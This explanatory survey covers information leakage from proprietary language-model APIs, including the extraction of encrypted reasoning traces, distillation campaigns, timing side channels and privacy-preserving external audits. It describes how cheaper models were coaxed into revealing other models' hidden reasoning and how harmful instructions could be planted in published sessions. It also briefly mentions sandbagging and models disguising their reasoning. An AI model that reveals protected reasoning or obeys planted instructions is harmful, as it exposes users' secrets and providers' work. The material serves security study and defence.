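A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the customer's software continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one. The model can build on its earlier reasoning only if it receives that too. The provider could store the reasoning on its own servers, but Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that providers avoid this by giving the customer an encrypted copy to return with the next request.

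The encryption hides the text from competitors who might train on it. The encrypted block also includes an authentication tag, a short code calculated with a secret key, which lets the provider reject altered blocks. No provider had published the details by July 2026, but Panfilov and colleagues inferred from their tests that each provider used a single key for all its customers and models. This let customers delete old messages or switch to a cheaper model mid-conversation without losing the reasoning so far.

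The service must decrypt a record before a model can use it, and the decrypted text then becomes part of the model's input. From that point, the text stays secret only if the model refuses to repeat it. If several models accept the same record, its secrecy depends on the one that refuses least reliably. Models differ a lot in how reliably they refuse, as the base and chat versions of Llama 2 did when researchers asked them to repeat hidden prompts.

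In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green showed that customers could reuse these blocks outside the conversations that produced them. Panfilov and colleagues quote Green as saying that the providers did not acknowledge that this had any security implications.

### Reading a record through a weaker model

Panfilov and colleagues tested which models would accept a record from another model, and found that most would.

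| Provider | Records accepted in July 2026 | Model used to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every Claude model tested accepted the others' records, except that only Fable 5 accepted its own | Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models accepted each other's records and those of earlier models, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not accept theirs | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Every Gemini model in the main comparison accepted the others' records | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

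The strongest models had extensive training to keep their reasoning private. Cheaper models from the same developers had less of this training, and the researchers got them to write out the stronger models' reasoning records in plain text. Haiku 4.5 did this readily, while GPT-5.6 Luna took more varied and repeated attempts. At Haiku's prices, reading 10,000 records of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720. The method did not work on Fable 5's records because no weaker model accepted them.

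Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with the text they recovered, so they checked its length instead. Providers charge for reasoning by the token and report how many tokens each record contains. For most of 120 programming problems, the recovered text had about as many tokens as the provider reported. This is good evidence that the text wasn't a short summary or a partial copy, but a model could still have changed some words without changing the length. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't verify every token.

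The researchers reported the problem to the providers before publishing, and all the providers acknowledged the report. Afterwards, the same attacks no longer worked. Anthropic told the press that it had begun building "short-term mitigations", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

### Records from other people's sessions

The blocks also worked across accounts, so a customer could read records from someone else's conversation. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks, to let others check or continue the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published sessions and recovered 315,320 reasoning records from them, about 47 per session. They used a language model to search the records for private information.

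Only 0.3 percent of the records contained a genuine item, but because each session has many records, 4.9 percent of the sessions leaked at least one. The items from real users, rather than from benchmark tests with invented identities, included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. The researchers deleted the items after counting them.

Of the 704 private items from real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions. Others were probably in text that the developer had removed before publishing, without realising that the model had repeated it in its reasoning. Asking an agent to clean up a session often made the leak worse, because the model listed in its reasoning the secrets it was about to remove. Developers can't redact a reasoning block they can't read, so the only safe option is to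 delete the whole block.

A reasoning record can also contain material that a model's safety training keeps out of its answers. When asked in one test how carmakers could prevent theft, Opus 4.8 gave harmless advice, but its reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material. Developers are reluctant to train it out, because a model penalised for its reasoning might learn to disguise it.

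The authentication tag proves that the provider's model wrote a record, but not that the record belongs to the conversation it appears in. Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by publishing a session with a harmful instruction inside one of its records. A user who continued that session would pass the instruction to the model but couldn't see it.

### Looking for copied reasoning in other models

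The researchers used the recovered records to look for signs that other developers had already trained on them. They took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and started an open model's reasoning with the first 1 percent of Opus 4.8's. The open model wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. The researchers then measured how many short word sequences its answer shared with the start of Opus's answer, using the closest match from each batch of samples.

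| Model answering | Source of the opening | Subject | Overlap without the opening | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.337 | 0.359 |
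| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |

A few words of Opus's reasoning made Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answer much more like Opus, and the overlap between their answers rose on 29 of the 30 questions. The same words had almost no effect on Inkling, an American open model, and an opening from Inkling had little effect on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were also much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash at predicting the text of the recovered records.

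Panfilov and colleagues warned that this analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". The set of questions was small, the recovered records may have contained errors, and the researchers did not control how the open models were served. The resemblance might also have come from training Kimi K3 on Claude's visible answers, or on text by Claude that other people had published, without any hidden records. Moonshot denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation.

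### The 2026 campaigns

Evidence that companies tried to obtain hidden reasoning comes mainly from the providers and the US government. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of harvesting Claude's outputs. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning later in its campaign.

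US security agencies made broader accusations in September. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a joint advisory from CISA, the NSA and the FBI named six companies that it said had extracted billions of tokens from American models. The companies allegedly used pools of premium accounts and unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. Per-account quotas do little to limit an operator that has thousands of accounts.

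On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort aimed specifically at reasoning records. OpenAI claimed that the operators had manipulated models into reproducing the reasoning, and had not broken its encryption or entered its databases. According to OpenAI's account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

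OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the centre of the campaign, but was not sure that all the operators were working together. It described the requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful" and didn't publish a success rate. The 16,000 requests therefore show a determined effort to obtain records, but it is unclear how many succeeded. Anthropic has accused Moonshot more directly. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into text in new sessions.

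### How the providers changed their services

Anthropic and OpenAI have since limited where a record can be used. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic stopped older models from reading the records of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use a record from Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI introduced similar restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the GPT-6.2 models tie each record to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed.

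These limits don't stop a customer from asking a model to reveal reasoning from its own conversation. Panfilov and colleagues pointed out that encrypted records can never be more than "semi-hidden", because any model that receives one has to process its contents. Both providers therefore also use classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and OpenAI has trained its newer models to refuse them.

OpenAI measured the combined effect in an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November, reported that the average success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 percent on GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, to 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's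 *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Even a low success rate can matter when attackers send many requests. At a 54 percent success rate, 16,000 requests would have given the operators about 8,600 records, compared with about 32 at 0.2 percent. Real attackers may do better or worse than OpenAI's six attacker models, so this is only a rough estimate of the improvement.

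Anthropic's figure comes from actual use. On 12 October, the company claimed that the data harvested in such campaigns had fallen by about 90 to 99 percent, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic based this on the number of reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform. It can count only the extraction it detects, so a new method that evaded detection would make the reduction look larger than it was. Nobody outside the companies has audited either set of results, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its defences will hold.

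The defences also affect legitimate customers. Some developers had to rewrite software that edited earlier parts of a conversation. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block, to make repeated attempts expensive. It claims the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, which could still be almost 1,000 in every million.

The fixes don't automatically protect blocks that people have already published. If a provider retires the old keys and refuses to decrypt anything encrypted with them, nobody can read those blocks through its models again. But customers would then lose the reasoning in their old sessions, unless the provider first issued new versions of the blocks to customers who could prove the sessions were theirs.

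### Whether a rival needs the record

Hiding a model's reasoning record protects its abilities only if a rival can't learn them from what remains visible. Most services still return an answer and a summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, 2026) trained a model to write detailed reasoning that could have connected a given question, answer and summary. The synthetic reasoning overlapped heavily with the true reasoning in cases where they could see it.

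The synthetic reasoning was also useful for training. Panfilov and colleagues recount that Zhang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 10,000 questions, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the results. The small model scored 76.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4 percent when it learned from answers alone. The student model doesn't need the original model's reasoning, as long as it gets a plausible way of reaching the answer.

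Further training may make the exact record even less valuable. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct solutions, so the model can improve without anyone else's reasoning. Javaheri, Britton and colleagues found in September 2026 that training on data available from ordinary APIs, followed by reinforcement learning, produces gains equal to those from full hidden traces. If that holds generally, hiding the record protects little that a well-equipped rival couldn't get another way.

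Reinforcement learning alone is limited because it can reward only solutions that the student sometimes produces. Panfilov and colleagues, citing related work by Javaheri and colleagues, say that training on reasoning can lead the student to correct solutions it was previously unlikely to find. The first stage of training therefore still matters, but the September result casts doubt on whether that stage requires the hidden text.

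OpenAI's November post includes an experiment on the same question that measured cyberattack skills. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from what users normally see, including final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other also learned from the exact reasoning. Neither copy trained on attacks, so the experiment measured how much training on harmless work improved skills that someone could misuse.

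After the initial training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when both students had the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities.

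Its results support a narrower claim. The exact record gave a clear advantage early in training, but reinforcement learning removed or reversed most of it, which broadly agrees with Javaheri and colleagues. The remaining advantage still matters for safety, since someone planning a serious attack might pay for the extra computation. The comparison was with a student that had learned from summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection a provider would gain by withholding summaries too.

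Hiding the record therefore probably makes copying slower and more expensive without preventing it. It protects the private information in a record better, because a rival who invents plausible reasoning from an answer and a summary won't recover a password that appears in neither.

### What users lose when reasoning is hidden

Users can sometimes detect mistakes or deception by reading a model's reasoning. The main objection to hiding the reasoning is that only the provider's staff and others the provider chooses can then check it. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, showing users the unedited reasoning would be safer because many more people would be watching for problems.

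Summaries of a model's reasoning can leave out important parts of it. For one competition geometry problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a steady calculation from the lengths of the sides. In the recovered record, the model recognised the problem and stated its answer before calculating anything. Someone who read only the summary would have thought that the model had worked out the answer, when it had apparently remembered it. Panfilov and colleagues found many such summaries but did not measure how common they were.

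Full reasoning records aren't always informative. Some of the recovered GPT-5 reasoning was in broken sentences that were hard to follow, and publishing it would help users less than publishing clear reasoning. There is also a safety argument for keeping reasoning private, because a model can then consider a dangerous subject and decide how to answer safely without revealing the details. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the records of older models, whose abilities are no longer worth much to a rival.

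Some defences against distillation could also mislead people who are testing a model. The US agencies recommended that providers vary the responses they give to suspected distillers, or send the suspects' requests to a less capable model without telling them. An outside evaluator who sends thousands of automated requests may look much like a distiller. If a provider mistook the evaluator for one, the evaluator could publish results for the wrong model.

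### What response times reveal about other users

A service that never returns reasoning or probabilities still reveals how long it took to respond, which depends partly on what other customers have sent. Before a model generates its first token, it computes attention values for every token in the prompt. Many services keep these values for a while, a technique called prompt caching. When a new prompt starts with the same tokens as an earlier one, the service reuses the values for the shared part and responds sooner.

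If customers share a cache, one can learn what another has sent. Suppose a lawyer submits a long contract for review, and someone at a rival firm guesses which company the client is. They can submit the same standard contract with that company's name in it. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account sent a prompt, and a second account then sent another that began with the same 4,750 letters. The researchers compared 250 response times collected this way with 250 for completely new prompts.

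Network delays and busy servers also affect response times, so Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the shares of repeated and new prompts answered within the same time. For example, if 60 percent of the repeated prompts but only 20 percent of the new ones got a response within 0.3 seconds, the gap at that point is 40 percentage points. The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring without caching. With 250 response times for each kind of prompt, that requires a gap of about 27 points.

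| Sharing detected | Providers |
|---|---|
| Between all customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI (embedding model), Perplexity, Replicate |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic, OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

The last row doesn't prove that those services had no caches. DeepSeek had announced one, but the test did not find it.

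This channel confirms guesses but doesn't recover unknown text, so it is most dangerous when a prompt is predictable apart from one detail. A correct guess is easier to detect when that detail comes early. If the company's name is near the start of the contract, a correct guess lets the service reuse almost the whole document, and the effect is easy to measure. If the name is at the end, the service can reuse nearly everything even when the guess is wrong, so a correct guess makes little difference.

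An attacker can't average out the noise in response times by repeating a guess, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and makes later attempts fast too. A single measurement is unreliable on many services. When Gu and colleagues tried to tell repeated prompts from new ones by their response times, most services scored between 0.70 and 0.90, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Replicate scored 1.00 because its responses included an accurate time from its own server.

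### What response times reveal about a model

The same test indicated that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only transformer, which the company had not published. A service can reuse values for the start of a prompt only if those values don't depend on what comes later, as in a decoder-only transformer. In an encoder, every token draws on all the others, so changing the last word of the input changes the values at every position and leaves nothing to reuse.

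Almost all chat models are decoder-only, but some embedding models are not. Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small responded faster to a prompt that had the same beginning as an earlier one but a different ending, which is strong evidence that the model is decoder-only. OpenAI had not disclosed this, but a customer could infer it from response times without examining the embeddings.

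A provider can stop leakage between customers by giving each one a separate cache, but it must then repeat computation when different customers send the same text. Sharing a cache within an organisation avoids some of this repetition, but creates a slight risk that staff could learn about each other's confidential requests. Even with separate caches, a customer can still learn about the architecture by running the test with two prompts of their own. Gu and colleagues told the providers about their results in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. The results are two years old, so they are weak evidence of which services share caches now.

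Response times also vary while a model is writing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Predictable text arrives faster than unusual text because the large model accepts more of the drafted tokens. If it accepts all of a four-token draft, it can add one of its own and return five tokens at once, but if it rejects the first, it returns only one.

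Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr (2024) showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a service can infer details of the conversation from the traffic's timing. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or programming, with over 90 percent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or work out which language the user was writing in. The observer doesn't need an account with the service, so no access tier restricts them.

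A provider could hide the pattern by sending tokens at a steady rate, but that rate would have to be slow enough for the least predictable passages, so the user would lose much of the speed gained from speculative decoding. Sending tokens in larger groups would preserve more of the speed, but it would hide only part of the pattern, and the reply would arrive in bursts.

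## Limiting leakage while allowing deeper access

A developer can limit leakage while still allowing outside access if it returns less information, for example by rounding probabilities or capping the number of queries. It can also run outsiders' experiments on its own servers and send back only the results. This allows much deeper study of a model, but the results still depend on the withheld parts and can reveal something about them.

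### Rounding, noise and shorter lists

Suppose a service returns logits rounded to the nearest 0.1. A token with a true logit of 1.237 appears as 1.2, however often the customer asks. But if the customer can add a small bias to the logit, the returned value switches to 1.3 once the bias reaches 0.013. The customer knows the switch happens at 1.25, so they can subtract 0.013 to recover 1.237. This no longer works on a service like OpenAI's, where logit bias doesn't affect the returned values.

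Random variation between queries, like the fluctuations in GPT-4.1's log-probabilities, can also undo rounding. If the fluctuations are larger than the rounding step, a true value of 1.237 will sometimes be rounded to 1.2 and sometimes to 1.3 or another nearby value, so averaging many answers gives a result close to 1.237.

A customer can also average out noise that a developer adds on purpose, as long as each answer has a new, independent error. If the errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* answers has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. When *σ* is 0.1, a customer needs 100 answers to reduce the error to 0.01 and 10,000 to reduce it to 0.001. Each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many queries, so noise makes precise measurement harder but not impossible.

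A developer can calculate the noise from the prompt, so that repeating a prompt always gives the same error and averaging the answers doesn't remove it. This doesn't help much against someone trying to recover weights, who would vary the prompts anyway. Every prompt passes through the same weights, so each answer gives another equation for them, and the errors average out across prompts.

Noise protects better when an attacker has only one noisy copy of the secret. Someone who steals a database of embeddings can't request a second version of each vector. This is probably partly why moderate noise worked so well against Vec2Text, at least when the attacker had trained only on clean vectors.

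Returning fewer probabilities removes information that averaging can't restore. This is why Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes did much worse with only 20 visible logits per answer. Returning fewer probabilities protects much less if customers can use logit bias to choose which tokens are included.

### What a query budget can prevent

A cap on queries limits the total information a customer can receive. Suppose a service returns 20 log-probabilities per token, each stored in 16 bits. That comes to 40 bytes per token, so a customer limited to a million tokens receives at most 40 MB. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, 350 times as much.

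40 MB isn't enough to copy arbitrary weights exactly. 40 MB is 320 million bits, so the customer could receive any one of at most 2^320,000,000 sets of answers, each leading to one best guess at the weights. But there are 2^112,000,000,000 possible sets of weights. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that the guess is correct is practically zero. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because each choice can depend only on answers already received.

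The 40 MB covers only the log-probabilities. The service also has to send the IDs of the 20 tokens, which roughly doubles the total for a vocabulary of 128,000 but leaves it far below 14 GB.

The same calculation shows how much weaker the limit is for other interfaces. The figures in the table are for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

| Returned for each token | Size | Tokens needed to carry 14 GB |
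|---|---|---|
| The chosen token only | 17 bits | 6.6 billion |
| 20 log-probabilities | 40 bytes | 350 million |
| Hidden states at every layer | 262 KB | 53,000 |

These are minimums, and a real attack might need far more tokens or fail. But a budget that rules out exact copying from log-probabilities does almost nothing to prevent copying from activations, because a user could process 53,000 tokens by submitting a short novel.

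The bound also assumes the attacker knows nothing about the weights in advance. If the withheld model is a public model with a LoRA correction, the attacker needs only the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction takes up 131 KB, compared with 34 MB for the whole matrix. About 300 such corrections would fit in a 40 MB budget.

Small secrets fit easily into any useful budget. A model's width takes two bytes. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 64-token system prompt takes at most 120 bytes, which is no more than the log-probabilities for three tokens take. Extracting the secret may require many more queries than these sizes suggest, but the counting argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

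The argument doesn't limit distillation either, which doesn't copy the weights. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's experiment used a larger model's responses to 10,000 questions. If each response were 1,000 tokens long, the responses would contain at most about 21 MB of information.

A budget restricts an attacker only if the attacker can't open more accounts. The July 2026 campaign to extract OpenAI's reasoning records averaged about four requests per user, so no practical budget per account would have stopped it. Checks on identity, payment and employer make it harder to pool accounts, but they also exclude some honest users. Budgets are probably more effective for a small group of vetted researchers, because a developer can hold their institutions responsible.

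### What differential privacy would guarantee

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what someone can learn about one record in a dataset, such as one patient's file. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in that record. A randomised calculation *M* is differentially private with parameter *ε* if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

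With an *ε* of 0.1, adding the patient's file can raise the probability of any result by at most 11 percent. Someone who sees the result can't tell with much confidence whether the file was in the dataset.

The guarantee weakens with each query to account for averaging. If a service adds new noise to every answer, the values of *ε* add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 have a total of 10. The file could then make some combination of answers up to 22,000 times as likely. A tighter calculation that allows a one-in-a-million chance of failure reduces the total to about 6, which is still a weak guarantee. The service therefore has to set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

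A developer can avoid this problem for training data by adding the noise during training. The guarantee then covers the finished weights and everything anyone calculates from them, however many queries they send. But it protects one document at a time. If the same passage appears in 100 documents, the *ε* for all of them together is 100 times as large. The popular books that language models reproduce at length probably appear many times in the training data.

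Differential privacy isn't a practical way to hide the weights or the system prompt. To hide a system prompt, the service would have to give nearly the same answers whichever prompt it used, which would make the prompt useless. The same is true of the weights. Differential privacy doesn't prevent distillation either, because the model's outputs can still reveal general skills and facts that it learned from many documents.

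### Running experiments on the developer's servers

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) wrote that once someone has a copy of data, the owner has no technical means of controlling how they use it. They called this the copy problem, and proposed letting people get the answer to a question without receiving the data behind it. For instance, a researcher could learn the average weight of newborns in a city without the hospitals sharing their records.

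Trask and colleagues distinguished input privacy from output privacy. A system has input privacy if whoever does the calculation can't see the data, and output privacy if whoever receives the result can't work backwards to the data. For example, if a city had only one newborn in a week, the average birth weight for that week would reveal that baby's weight even if the calculation were perfectly secret. Differential privacy is their main technical tool for output privacy. Most tools for remote research on AI models provide input privacy, so they need separate rules about results.

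Researchers already study large open models remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) presents software for writing experiments, which turns each one into a list of operations and sends the list to a shared service that performs them as the model runs. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 made the model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also calculate gradients or change weights. They receive only the values they mark for saving.

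NDIF hosts large models to spare researchers the expense of running them. The models' weights are public, so NDIF doesn't need to keep them secret and users can save any value. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model, but would have to decide which values users could save. A user who could save the activations on both sides of a linear layer could work out the layer's weights, even though the weights never left the server.

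Casper and colleagues described a more closely supervised arrangement, in which an auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits the code to run on the real ones. The developer can read the code first and reject anything that tries to copy weights. The drawback is that the developer also learns how the auditor plans to test the model.

### Keeping the test secret as well

Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret. A developer who sees them might train a model on them, perhaps by accident, and the score would then no longer measure general ability. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this with Volkswagen's cars, which detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

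They defined the problem using sets. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide and *R*_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*_E and *R*_M be the corresponding sets for what the evaluator hides and the owner needs. There is a mutual privacy problem if both

*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator may need activations that the owner wants to hide, while the owner wants to watch the evaluator's queries to check that they stay within the agreement.

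An ordinary API protects only the model's owner, since the evaluator has to trust the owner not to record the questions. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the API. Bucknall and colleagues suggested that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets. That would take no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and developers would have to give up some control.

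A secure enclave could replace some of that trust with hardware. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Before sending anything to the enclave, each party checks a signed record of the software the enclave is running, a process called attestation. The model's owner then sends the encrypted model, the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, and the enclave decrypts both.

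*Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that an enclave doesn't by itself protect the two parties' secrets. It runs whatever program they load, and that program could send the questions to the developer. Both parties therefore have to agree on the code and on who receives the results.

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this procedure in 2024. They used public substitutes for the secret material: GPT-2 for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, so most of the time went to writing the evaluation and getting it approved. The enclave hardware slows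 computation by less than 5 percent.

The researcher who ran the test could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The participants also warned that a larger model spread across many processors might leak information through the timing of messages between processors. Encryption hides the contents of those messages but not their timing.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such evaluation of a proprietary model with secret questions. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts for eliciting content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and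 Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

This pilot addressed a real mutual privacy problem, but the accounts of it come from the organisations that took part. It tested a small model, and both evaluations relied on prompts and responses. It is therefore good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can keep their secrets from each other during a black-box test, but weak evidence about how safely outsiders could study a closed model's activations.

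Keeping the test secret also has a drawback. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known how they planned to test. Bucknall and colleagues replied that auditors could get many of the same benefits from deeper access and more information about the model, while remaining more independent.

### What approved results reveal

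A common rule for protecting data is to release only totals and averages. In 2023, OpenMined and the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study the platform's recommendation algorithm without seeing the underlying data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that this avoided an extensive legal review and made the process much easier for both sides. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, worked with OpenMined on a similar demonstration in which outsiders queried a private training dataset.

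Averages can still reveal individual values. Suppose a researcher requests the average activation of one neuron over 100 texts and gets 0.52, then requests the average over the first 99 and gets 0.50. Multiplying each average by the number of texts gives totals of 52 and 49.5, so the activation for the last text is 2.5. A service can refuse such pairs of requests from one user, but may not detect them if two users make one request each.

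Even averages over thousands of texts can reveal a layer's weights if they are detailed enough. The least-squares formula for a linear layer uses two matrices, *YX*ᵀ and *XX*ᵀ. Each is a sum over every position in the text, so a rule that allowed totals would allow both, and together they give the layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each matrix has about 17 million entries, so the rule would also have to limit how many numbers a result can contain.

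The counting bound is much more useful when results are small. An accuracy score with four decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, or about 13 bits. Even if a dishonest researcher's code could read all the weights and hide them in the digits of its scores, it would need more than 8 billion scores to export 14 GB. But a single score could encode the model's width. Code review can catch obvious tricks, though the reviewer needs enough time and skill to follow the code.

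On-site review avoids sending detailed results outside the company. The auditors work at the developer's offices with full access to the model, and the developer controls what they take away. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site review gives auditors more flexibility than a remote service, but they have to travel. They will also remember what they learn, and although nobody can memorise 7 billion weights, an auditor could easily remember the architecture or an unusual training method.

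### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds no failures may have missed the inputs that cause them. Black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. These tests also examine the model and its safety filters together, so if a dangerous request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

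Gradients let an auditor search for failures much more efficiently. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising a prompt on an open model, where they had full access, then trying it on the closed ones. Access to hidden states also lets auditors look for evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. If a probe can't detect the user's politics in the hidden states, that is stronger evidence against the suspicion than a set of neutral answers, although a better probe might still detect them.

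*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests are easy to repeat and work on any kind of model. They also show how the system behaves in practice, while the meaning of an activation can be uncertain. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, so it doesn't conflict much with Casper and colleagues' argument.

Newer evidence supports deeper access, but it comes mainly from open models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by Che, Hofstätter and others as evidence that manipulating a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that prompts miss. It also cites work suggesting that probes could help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. According to the paper, no outside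 evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Minder and colleagues' comparison of activation access with extra prompts also supports deeper access.

Even removing log-probabilities, a restriction intended to slow attackers, also slows honest evaluators because they need more queries. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering a one-word question correctly. An evaluator who can see the right answer's log-probability learns this from a single query. Estimating it from sampled answers with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 525 queries, and the evaluator has to repeat this for each question.

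Many deep tests don't require detailed results. The probe for political bias reads thousands of hidden states, but the auditor mainly needs its accuracy, which is one number. A developer could run this test on its own servers and reveal very little. Exploratory work is harder to support because researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for may need to examine the activations directly.

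### The developers' objections

The most serious objection to deeper access is that evaluators could take or leak valuable information. Charnock and colleagues accept that log-probabilities, activations and gradients can help someone reverse-engineer a model. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and test its safety filters would also learn how to defeat those filters. Some evaluators work for several companies and might carry what they learn from one to another, even unintentionally.

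Casper and colleagues reply that developers can combine technical, legal and physical safeguards. An API can give access to internals without releasing the weights, and the developer can record every action and close accounts automatically when the evaluation ends. Confidentiality agreements give evaluators a strong reason to behave well. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit those employees.

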